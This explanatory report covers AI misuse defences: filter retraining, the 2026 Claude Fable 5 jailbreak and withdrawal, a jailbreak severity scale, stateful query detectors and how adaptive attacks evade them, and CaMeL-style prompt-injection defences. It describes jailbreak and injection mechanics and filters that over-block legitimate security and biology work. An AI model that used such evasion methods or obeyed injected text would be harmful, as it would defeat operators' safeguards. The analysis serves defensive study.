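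Sangfor avoids most forgetting by training every version from the same starting point on all the examples it has kept. The drawback is that the training set grows with every threat. After six rounds, scores on five of six general tests were higher than at the start, and the sixth was 0.2 points lower, although it had fallen by more than three points along the way. The system also blocks the immediate release of a new version if its score on any earlier threat has dropped by more than five points. This rule compares each version only with the one before, so if an operator used no other check, scores could still fall by a few points at every update.

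Updates can also create false positives, because a filter trained on many disguised attacks may learn to block the disguise rather than the harmful request. *DARWIN* reduces this risk by training on harmless requests in the same disguises. Its filter allowed 98.8% of questions in a test of everyday practical reasoning. A version trained without harmless examples allowed only 58.2%, though it caught more harmful requests. Le and colleagues' rules had a similar but much smaller effect. The agent's refusal rate on a set of legitimate tasks rose from zero to 5.1%, and its overall performance was slightly worse when the system kept adding rules than when the rules stayed fixed.

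Small increases in the false positive rate add up if a filter is repaired often. At Sangfor's rate, an operator would make about 90 repairs a year. If each raised the false positive rate by only 0.01 percentage points, a service with 10 million exchanges a day would be blocking about 90,000 more harmless exchanges a day by the end of the year. An operator in a hurry may also block too much at first, because widening the range of blocked requests takes less time than training the filter to make a finer distinction. Anthropic, which updated its classifiers for Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, describes a similar trade-off, in which a wider safety margin catches more dangerous requests but also blocks more benign ones.

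Finally, faster repairs leave less time for testing. Anthropic's testers spent roughly 1,700 hours attacking Cunningham and colleagues' final system. A hundred people working at once would need 17 hours to repeat that, which is longer than Sangfor usually takes to make a repair. An operator who updates every few days therefore has to rely mostly on automated tests, and Sangfor's automated tests are fixed collections. Every update also makes the previous adaptive test less informative.

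An operator can limit the damage from a faulty update by releasing it to a small share of users first and going back to the old version if problems appear. This is better at revealing false positives than missed attacks, because legitimate users complain when the filter blocks them, but attackers have no reason to report attacks that get through.

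## A filter bypassed and replaced: Claude Fable 5 in June 2026

In June 2026, the US government barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most capable public model three days after its release, because researchers had found a way past the model's filters. Anthropic took the model offline for everyone, trained a new classifier and brought the model back on July 1. Few operators have described a repair in as much detail, although most of the information comes from Anthropic.

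### Three days online

On June 9, Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Mythos 5, with its cybersecurity filters lifted, went to a small group of organisations that defend important software. Claude Fable 5, the public version, had filters for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's answers to train a competing model. These filters extended Anthropic's earlier Constitutional Classifiers. When one of them flagged a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead. Anthropic reported at launch that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

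Before release, outside testers attacked the filters for more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. Another partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's harmful single-message requests about cyberattacks, with or without any of 30 published jailbreak techniques. That second test was static, but AISI had more success using its own attacks. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, AISI found a jailbreak for single exchanges within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic described this as progress towards a universal jailbreak. In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic judged its cyber safeguards extremely difficult, though not impossible, to break.

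Amazon researchers then found a way of prompting Fable 5 that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code demonstrating how to exploit the vulnerability. Cai and Haslett (2026) report in Politico's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the problem with the White House on June 11. A person familiar with Amazon's discussions said the administration had asked the company, an investor in Anthropic, for feedback. Officials then spent a day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily.

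On the afternoon of June 12, the government imposed export controls that barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026), called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced models. Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary system for vetting such models before release.

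The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned the next day.

### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Anthropic expected people to find some jailbreaks and tried to limit what each one could achieve. It set the classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, a buffer it calls the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the company made this margin much wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

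Suppose a filter scores requests from 0 to 1. Clearly harmful requests score above 0.8, ambiguous ones between 0.6 and 0.8, and harmless ones below 0.6. A filter with no margin blocks everything above 0.6, so a disguise that lowers scores by 0.2 gets every ambiguous request through. If the operator lowers the threshold to 0.3, the same disguise helps only requests that would have scored between 0.3 and 0.5, which are harmless. A clearly harmful request now needs a disguise that lowers its score by more than 0.5. But the filter also blocks every harmless request that scores between 0.3 and 0.6.

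Anthropic classifies jailbreaks by how far past this margin they reach. A minor jailbreak unblocks requests inside the margin, or sometimes ambiguous ones, but not the core harmful behaviour. A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak unblocks a whole class of harmful behaviour. Anthropic considered every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by June 30 to be minor.

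The margin was acceptable partly because a blocked user still got an answer from Opus 4.8. The filters triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but they could still constantly interrupt people who work in security. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told the trade publication CSO that the filters had rerouted his routine work responding to break-ins and detecting attacks.

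### What the new classifier fixed

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Someone who kept retrying might still get an answer, but Anthropic expects such answers to lack the detail an attacker would need.

The repair targeted this one technique, and the 99% figure doesn't measure how well the classifier handles variations on it. Peng and colleagues' retrained filter was much better at stopping familiar jailbreaks than altered ones, and the new classifier may have a similar gap.

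It also flagged harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Anthropic did not say how much more often. Coding is one of the main uses of Fable 5, so even a small increase would have affected many people.

Blocking the technique may have withheld very little. The filter sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, and Anthropic found in tests that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration. Users could have got the same help from Opus 4.8 unless its own safeguards stopped them.

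### What the two sides disagreed about

The administration treated a known vulnerability in such a capable model as sufficient reason to withdraw it. Officials told Cai and Haslett that they believed Fable 5 posed security risks and had come to doubt Anthropic's assurances about its safeguards. According to CNAS, the Commerce Department acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports for Fox Business that a senior official said the company's handling of the vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust.

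This position is stronger than Amazon's modest report might suggest. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic described as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than any other model and nearly all human experts. Filters were one of the main barriers between that ability and the public. A demonstration also shows only the minimum a technique can extract, and the researchers had used the public version for two days, which gave them little time to find out how much more was possible. An official who had to decide on June 12 could not have known that the bypass was minor.

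Anthropic argued that the bypass exposed no capability that weaker models lacked. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the vulnerabilities as few, minor and already known. It added that every safeguard in the industry has narrow jailbreaks, so recalling models over them would halt almost all new releases. When the company later tested weaker models, several, including GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the exploit demonstration.

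These tests support Anthropic's account of what the report contained, but they are weaker evidence about what else the technique could have unlocked. Anthropic says the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos. It also says that researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. The government later lifted the controls, which is consistent with these claims, but it did so only after Anthropic had blocked the technique.

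Anthropic described the bypass as a borderline case, but its later list of what its filters should block casts some doubt on that description. Anthropic classes finding vulnerabilities that other models can already find as low-risk, and says its filters block much of this work only as a safety margin. But it classes developing exploits as high-risk and intends Fable 5 to block it for all ordinary users. The one exploit demonstration arguably belongs in the high-risk class, even though a much weaker model could have written it.

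### A scale for the severity of jailbreaks

Anthropic and the government had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was, so Anthropic began drafting a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It published a first version in early July. This version covers only jailbreaks related to cybersecurity and scores them on four criteria.

| Criterion | Low score | High score |
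|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools, including weaker models, can do the same | Even experts work significantly faster |
| Breadth | Works for a narrow target | Works for many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Needs skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | Takes specialist knowledge to find | Already widely known |

The scores add up to a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Reviewers can raise the level if they think it understates the danger, but they can't lower it. If a jailbreak scores zero for capability gain, the scoring stops and it gets level 0.

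Capability gain depends on what other tools are available at the time. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious before anyone else could find the flaw, but it would score zero today because every security scanner detects Log4Shell. A filter can therefore become less important as other tools catch up, even if it is no harder to bypass.

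By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would also score zero for capability gain, so the other three criteria would not matter. Anyone who accepts the scale and trusts Anthropic's tests of other models has therefore largely accepted the company's side of the June dispute. That trust is important because a developer that scores jailbreaks of its own product has an interest in low scores.

CNAS proposed a different arrangement four days before the controls ended. Its criteria also cover how widely a jailbreak works, how dangerous the unlocked content is and how easily others can obtain the method. It adds a criterion called depth, which is whether the jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also in long tasks that a model carries out as an agent. The larger difference is that government agencies would assess each jailbreak by reproducing it and its variants on models from across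 the industry. Testing variants would have addressed the question that Amazon's report left open in June.

Neither proposal has become a standard. In late November 2026, Anthropic's page still described its scale as an early draft.

### Narrowing the margin

Anthropic had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because building a more precise filter first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. The company introduced that filter on August 7. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the change reduced the number of biology requests passed to a weaker model by about 85% in its tests.

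Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts on the changes and retrained the classifier. Raising the threshold could achieve a similar reduction in false positives, but the filter would then miss more harmful requests. A classifier that gets better at separating harmless requests from harmful ones can produce fewer false positives without that loss. Anthropic checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research, but its announcement gives no false negative rate. Fable 5 continued to redirect requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so professional biologists still could not use it for much of their work.

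The cyber filters changed on September 1, when Anthropic released Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* reports that some users could see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per session. Customers had pressed for fewer interventions. The founder of a company that routes requests between AI models told Axios that his users wanted to depend less on Claude, partly because of them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 explains that the filters still had a wider margin than those for Claude Opus 5, because the new model was better at cyberattacks.

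Fable 5.1 also lets any user look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searches of compiled programs, which attackers are more likely to need because they often lack the source. Anthropic had described the June bypass as involving a codebase, so it now probably allows some of what it trained a classifier to block two months earlier. This fits Anthropic's view that the behaviour was low-risk all along. Comparing block rates from July and September would reveal little about security, because Anthropic had changed what it wanted the filter to block.

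### How well the case fits the snapshot argument

The gap in Fable 5's filters was almost certainly there at release, rather than a result of drift, because the filters had been public for only two days when Amazon's warning reached the White House. Piet and colleagues' detector, by contrast, lost accuracy over nine months as the jailbreaks in circulation changed. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the security company 0DIN worked against Fable 5 on its first day, down from 91 against Opus 4.8. 0DIN has a commercial interest in such findings, and some of the 11 may have concerned subjects that the filters did not cover. Still, more frequent retraining after release could not have prevented gaps that existed on the first day.

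The case supports the second premise, that some harmful inputs pass the filter, if the exploit demonstration counts as harmful. It is weaker evidence for the third, that attackers learn from repeated attempts, because Anthropic's account omits how many attempts Amazon's researchers made and what they learned from each.

The fourth premise compares the speed of attackers with the speed of repair, and the government's intervention distorted this comparison. At least 20 days passed between the discovery of the technique and the release of the new classifier, which is long compared with Sangfor's 16-hour repairs. However, the model was offline for nearly all of that time, so a criminal who had found the same technique on the first day could have used it for only about three days. The 20 days also included negotiations with the government and outside testing, so retraining may have taken much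 less time. Withdrawing a model limits exposure faster than any retraining could, but it also cuts off legitimate users.

Most of the dispute concerned the fifth premise, that an input which passes the filter gives the attacker what they wanted. Both sides agreed that Amazon's researchers had got past the filter, but they disagreed about whether this mattered when other models could give the same help. A separate public claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 raised the same issue. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic responded that getting past the model's trained refusals does not disable the classifiers, which run separately. Anthropic also said that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the rest contained only general information from public sources.

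### Evidence since the model returned

On June 30, Anthropic stated that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5. FAR.AI's tests in July found none either, though they excluded attacks that adapt to the target. By September, Anthropic's claim was narrower. ITPro's *Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.1 ‘sets a new standard for coding’* quotes the company as having no evidence of a "critical-severity jailbreak" for Fable 5, Opus 5 or Fable 5.1. On Anthropic's draft scale, a universal jailbreak could fall below critical if experts took months to find it and kept it secret. The September statement therefore does not rule out a universal jailbreak, although no source has confirmed one.

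*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), an independent study, found that the newer model was easier to jailbreak overall. Two kinds of automated attack succeeded in 8.19% of attempts against Fable 5.1, compared with 2.72% against Fable 5. The tests of the two models used different attacking models, and most of the requests concerned subjects outside the special filters. For requests about developing exploits or ransomware, which the filters do cover, success rates were close to zero for both models.

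To hear about jailbreaks sooner, Anthropic also set up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock and opened a programme on HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* praises the programme because anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing a confidentiality agreement and can also report it to other affected companies. But the programme pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, so a researcher who finds a way past the biology filters can't report it there.

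## Defences that do not depend on an up-to-date filter

An operator whose filter is out of date can still stop many attackers from getting what they want. The operator can make each attempt take more effort or money, which undermines the third premise, that attackers can try repeatedly and learn from the results. The operator can also restrict what a model can do after an attack gets past the filter, which undermines the fifth premise, that an input which passes gives the attacker what they wanted.

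### Making attempts costly

A filter that judges each exchange separately takes no account of an attacker's earlier attempts. Batch-level monitoring can detect patterns that no single exchange reveals, such as hundreds of slightly different versions of one blocked message. Operators usually respond by taking action on the account. A rate limit caps how many requests it can send in a given time, and a ban closes it. An identity check, such as a request for a payment card, phone number or official document, makes a closed account harder to replace. AISI expects that its automated attack would probably have got ordinary accounts banned.

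Suppose a search for a jailbreak needs 600,000 attempts, and the operator flags 1% of them and closes each account after 20 flags. An account then lasts 20 / 0.01 = 2,000 attempts on average, so the search uses about 300 accounts. The table shows how this changes with the share of attempts flagged, assuming each account costs $20.

| Attempts flagged | Attempts per account | Accounts used | Cost of accounts |
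|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 20,000 | 30 | $600 |
| 1% | 2,000 | 300 | $6,000 |
| 10% | 200 | 3,000 | $60,000 |
| 50% | 40 | 15,000 | $300,000 |

An attacker can make each account last longer by sending requests that the filter rarely blocks, but each of these requests reveals less about the filter. If the attacker sees only whether the filter blocked a request, each answer gives at most 1 bit of information when half are blocked and about 0.08 bits when 1% are. An attacker who is blocked 1% of the time therefore needs about 12 times as many requests to learn the same amount. But each account also lasts 50 times as long, so it yields up to 160 bits before it closes, compared with 40 when half the requests are blocked.

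Bans therefore favour slow, careful probing, and rate limits slow it further. With a limit of 1,000 requests a day per account, an attacker would need 600 days to send 600,000 requests from one account, but only two days from 300 accounts. Rate limits therefore achieve little unless accounts are hard to get.

Bans can also affect legitimate users. If a filter flags 0.05% of harmless requests, someone who sends 100 a day will collect 20 flags in 400 days, so the operator has to let old flags expire. A security engineer sending as many requests, whose ordinary work is flagged 1% of the time, would collect 20 flags in 20 days. The operator cannot distinguish this engineer from an attacker with the same flag rate without knowing who the customer is, which is one reason to give vetted organisations looser filters, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.

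A ban also provides the penalty for failure that a randomised filter needs to deter attackers.

### A detector of repeated queries

Researchers tested this approach on image classifiers before chatbots were common. An attacker who can see only a classifier's answers usually has to submit many similar versions of an image before the classifier mislabels one. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) describes a detector that looks for this repetition instead of judging whether any single image is hostile.

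The detector converts each image *x* into a list of 256 numbers, *E*(*x*), so that images that look alike get similar lists. It stores the lists for each account and compares every new image with the *k* most similar earlier ones:

*d*(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ ‖*E*(*x*) − *E*(*x*ᵢ)‖

Here *xᵢ* are the earlier images and *k* is 50. If the average distance *d*(*x*) falls below a threshold, the operator closes the account. Chen and colleagues set the threshold to flag 0.1% of ordinary images.

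Two existing attacks triggered the detector 288 and 6,377 times on average before producing one misclassified image, so an attacker would have needed about that many accounts. Chen and colleagues then adapted the attacks to their detector, but the most effective version still triggered it 97 times.

They also estimated how much time and money an attacker with one account would need to avoid detection altogether. If the operator kept each query for 100 hours, producing a single image would take more than a year. If it kept only the last 10,000 queries, the attacker would need about 970,000 queries, costing about $1,500 instead of $20. Storing 100 hours of queries would cost the operator at most 14 cents per user per month, even for the heaviest users. The defence therefore cost far less to run than to evade, although keeping users' queries creates a privacy risk.

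*Blacklight* (2020) criticised this detector as vulnerable to a persistent attacker with several accounts. Its own detector pools queries from all accounts and rejects suspicious ones without closing any account, so an attacker gains nothing by opening more accounts.

*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) showed that attackers can adapt to such detectors too. Each rejection or ban gives an attacker information about which queries the detector treats as similar, which the attacker can use to choose the next ones. Six existing attacks on small images never succeeded against Blacklight in their original form, but after adaptation they succeeded between 81% and 99% of the time. The extra queries would have cost the attacker from less than $1 to about $18 per image.

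Feng and colleagues made Blacklight stricter by raising its similarity threshold, but every attack still succeeded more than 63% of the time, and the false positive rate rose from 0.2% to 0.9%. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, studied the trade-off between catching attacks and avoiding false positives mathematically, and derived upper limits on how many attacks such detectors can catch. Harmless queries can also be very similar to each other, such as a series of stills from a security camera (*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, 2026).

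Chen and colleagues' detector did worse than they had expected. Feng and colleagues evaded it with fewer than 25 accounts per image, mainly because newer attacks needed far fewer queries. The detector cannot flag anything until an account has sent 50 images, and two of the attacks needed so few queries that they used only two or three accounts on average. Those two had the easier goal of causing any error. Three attacks that aimed for a particular wrong answer, as Chen and colleagues' main attacks had, used 18 to 21 accounts.

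An estimate of how many accounts an attack needs can therefore become outdated, just as a filter can. The example's estimate of 300 accounts depends on the search needing 600,000 attempts, and a better search method would reduce both numbers.

These results come mostly from images, where an attacker can make changes too small to notice. Feng and colleagues also ran a small test on a text classifier. Blacklight reduced the success rate of an existing attack from 100% to 0%, but a preliminary adapted attack succeeded 78% of the time. The adapted attack had to change a fifth of the words on average, which might spoil a request whose exact wording matters.

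### Attacks that monitoring misses

Besides looking for repetition, a language model's operator can review a user's earlier requests and answers together and block the user if they add up to misuse. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) describes this defence, which could catch someone who splits a harmful project into harmless-looking pieces. But it depends on the user keeping the same account, and attackers may switch between several.

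Combining weak signals is also difficult within a single conversation. In *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), a monitor that added up signs of harm across messages caught only about 12% of successful jailbreaks and flagged about 15% of harmless conversations.

Attackers can also buy access to a model from a reseller. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks and attributed the attackers' lower costs largely to hacking software combined with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*). An API lets software use a model directly. If a reseller sends many customers' requests through the same accounts, the operator cannot easily reconstruct what any one customer is doing. A ban then closes the reseller's account, but the attacker can buy access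 again. People who run an open model themselves have no operator monitoring them.

Attackers can hide most of their search for a working attack by practising on another model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their detector cannot catch attacks developed elsewhere, but Jain and colleagues found that such attacks often fail on the real target.

Finally, some attacks take too few attempts for monitoring to help much. Even if an operator flagged half of all attempts and closed accounts after 20 flags, Nasr and colleagues' median searches against detectors on Gemini 2.5 Pro would have needed only one or two accounts. Many users in Cisco Talos's logs simply claimed to have permission. Account-level measures can make a strong filter much harder to beat, but they add little to a weak one.

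They are also poorly suited to stopping prompt injection. The hidden instructions arrive through the victim's account, so a ban would punish the wrong person. An attacker can test the instructions first from a separate account, then place them on a web page without contacting the operator again.

### Separating instructions from data

Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's instructions and the text it has to read in a single stream. CaMeL, a defence that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, separates the two. It builds on the "dual LLM" pattern, proposed by the software developer Simon Willison in 2023, which divides an AI agent's work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to find some meeting notes and email a summary to a colleague.

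1. A planning model reads the request and a description of the available tools, but not the notes. It writes a short program to find the notes, have them summarised and email the summary to the colleague.
2. Ordinary software runs the program. It gives the notes to a reading model, which has no access to tools and can only return text.
3. The software stores the summary without showing it to the planning model.
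4. Before each use of a tool, the software checks whether its rules allow that tool to receive that data.

For the last step, CaMeL tags every piece of data with where it came from and who may read it, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains. If only the user's team may read the notes, for example, a rule can prevent the agent from emailing them, or a summary of them, to anyone else.

An instruction hidden in the notes can change the summary, but it cannot add a second email. This is called control-flow integrity, meaning that outside text cannot add an action to the plan. CaMeL does not rely on detecting attacks, so the guarantee holds however the attacker words the instruction, and a new kind of injection does not make the system outdated.

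The guarantee does not cover every failure. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), a formal analysis, gives an example in which an injection makes the reading model copy private notes into a reply that the plan was going to send anyway. CaMeL's tags stop this leak. But if a program chooses between two actions based on some data, the choice can reveal information about that data, and tags that follow only the data will miss it. CaMeL's strict mode, which the analysis does not cover, is designed to close this gap. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) warns that systems of this kind often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and says reviewers should examine how they do so.

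The guarantee can also fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) divided the tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark among specialised agents and ran 949 cases containing injections on each of five models. They measured the attack success rate, which is the share of cases in which the injection achieved its goal.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Extended CaMeL |
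|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

In every attack that succeeded despite CaMeL, one agent included outside text in its instructions to another. The second agent treated those instructions as a trusted request, so its planning model read the injection. The extended version stopped these attacks by sending outside text separately from instructions.

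The rates are weaker evidence than the guarantee. The benchmark's attacks did not adapt to the defence, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that GPT-5.5's rate of zero does not show that it would resist stronger attacks. They also tested CaMeL without any rules about where data may go. The guarantee does not depend on which attacks are tested, but it does depend on correct software, and CaMeL's current software fails to track some indirect influences of untrusted data.

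### What the separation costs

CaMeL makes agents less useful because they have to plan before seeing the data. An ordinary agent that opens a file and discovers it needs another can fetch it, but a CaMeL agent can do so only if it planned for that possibility. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this limitation caused most of the failures on ordinary tasks. Performance fell substantially for some models and generally less for the strongest ones, which seem better at planning ahead.

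The problem is greater for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had a planning model prepare for pop-ups, failed clicks and other events it would be unable to see. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branch points, compared with about 5 and 4 for tasks in AgentDojo. The strongest models kept at most 57% of their usual performance. Some small open models improved by up to 19%, probably because the detailed plans helped them.

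Foerster and colleagues also showed that an attacker can exploit the prepared paths. A misleading page can make the reading model report something false, so that the agent follows a planned path that serves the attacker, which could include visiting a malicious website. Rules about tools are less helpful here, because a click can do almost anything, depending on what is on the screen. The researchers tried comparing several sources of information about the page, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

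Some requests conflict with the design. If a user says "do what this email asks", the actions have to come from text that the planning model must not read. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (2026) points out that systems like CaMeL check where a value came from, not whether it is correct. An agent might therefore refuse to pay an invoice because the supplier's account number came from an outside document, even if the number is right. The user could approve the payment by hand, but people who approve many actions may stop checking them carefully.

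### An output check that held

A simpler defence checks output before it leaves the system. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 2.5 Pro instructions containing three secrets, including a password-like token and a database identifier. A second copy of the model made ten attempts per round to extract them, using the results to choose its next attempts. This was direct prompt injection, in which the attacker is the user.

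They tested nine configurations, including one with no defence. The table shows how long each of the main defences lasted before a leak score reached 0.9 out of 1. Each secret counted for 0.3.

| Defence | Round of the first severe leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the instructions | 49 |
| Markers around the user's text | 84 |
| Ranking the operator's instructions above the user's | 247 |
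| Security rules before and after the user's text | 277 |
| Checking the output in ordinary code | none in 500 |
| All of these together | none in 500 |

The output check blocks any answer that contains text from the model's instructions. Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks across repeated runs with the check, alone or combined with the other defences. When they ran all the other defences together without the check, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but none revealed a secret.

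The output check is also a filter, and nobody updated it during the test. It kept working because it looked for a short list of secrets that the operator already knew. An attacker can ask for a password in countless ways, which is why input screening failed so early, but the password stays the same. A filter does not become outdated when attackers change their wording if what it looks for does not depend on that wording.

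However, the test was almost certain to produce a perfect score. The researchers counted leaks by looking for exact matches, and the check used exact matches to block answers, so almost any answer that would have counted as a leak was blocked before it reached the attacker. If the model had reworded or encoded a secret, both the check and the score would have missed it, as Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The result therefore does not show that no secret could get out. The attacker also chose its next attempts partly by leak scores, which gave it little guidance when every score was zero. Some of the researchers work for Swept AI, which sells testing of AI systems.

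Operators can avoid the problem by keeping secrets out of the model's instructions, as the researchers also recommend. Separate software can hold a password, for example, and use it when the model requests an approved operation. Even an attacker who fully controls the model cannot make it reveal the password, because the model never had it.

### A proved limit and a measured remainder

In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, Shkolnikov (2026) distinguishes the part of a defence that is guaranteed from the part that is only likely to work. His system ranks every input by its source. The operator's instructions rank highest, followed by the user's request, documents and material from the web. Text keeps its rank even if it is written to look as though it came from a higher-ranked source.

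When the system combines inputs, the result takes the lowest rank among them:

rank(result) = min(rank₁, rank₂, …, rankₙ)

Ordinary code then allows an action only if the inputs that control it rank high enough. A web page can therefore supply facts for an answer but cannot authorise an email. Because there are only a few ranks, Shkolnikov could check the rules exhaustively for inputs up to a certain length. He found no violation in 8,729 configurations, and a proof extends the result to inputs of any length. The proof assumes that the operator labels sources correctly and that nobody has tampered with the code.

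The proof covers actions but not the text the model writes. To protect that text, the system has the model remove commands from lower-ranked material before using it, then labels each source. With an unmodified Gemma 4 26B, this raised the share of injections the system resisted from 27% to 94%, while quality on ordinary tasks fell by about 4%.

Shkolnikov then used a second model to attack the system adaptively, with up to ten attempts in each of 30 scenarios. The system resisted 87% of the injections, whether the attacker knew how it worked or saw only its answers. None of 12 attempts to trigger an unauthorised action succeeded. The samples are small and the developer ran the tests himself, so 87% is only a rough estimate, though the proof does not depend on these samples.

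A successful attack might make the model answer with a poem instead of a summary. This did not let the attacker send an email or spend money, but altered text can still do harm if a person acts on it. If an agent reports the wrong bank details and the user makes the payment, code that controls only the agent's actions will not prevent the loss. In a separate test with planted false facts, the system resisted 82% of attempts, compared with 67% without it, but the sample was too small to show a real difference.

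### Why jailbreaks are harder to contain

These defences work better against injections hidden in outside material than against jailbreaks. In an injection, the user and the attacker want different things, so software can use the user's request to decide which actions to allow, without knowing what an attack might look like. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, so CaMeL would treat a request for help with a weapon as trusted and plan how to fulfil it. Only the model's refusals or a safety filter could then stop it.

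The harm from a jailbreak is often the information itself, so there may be no later action for the software to block. One of the remaining wrong answers that Shkolnikov's system measures and tolerates could be exactly what a jailbreaker wants. An exact-match check does not help much, because dangerous instructions have no fixed wording. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a user might also ask for the instructions in code and decode them later.

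Keeping dangerous material out of the model's training data would be the closest equivalent to keeping a password out of the prompt. It would make the model less useful to people who study that material for legitimate reasons, and a capable model might still work some of it out.

Restricting tools helps when a jailbreaker wants the model to act. An agent without internet access cannot break into a company's network, though it might still write a program that the user could run elsewhere. When the user wants only information, operators have to rely more on monitoring accounts. If Anthropic is right that someone without expertise would need many answers to build a weapon, each request gives the operator another chance to notice the attempt.
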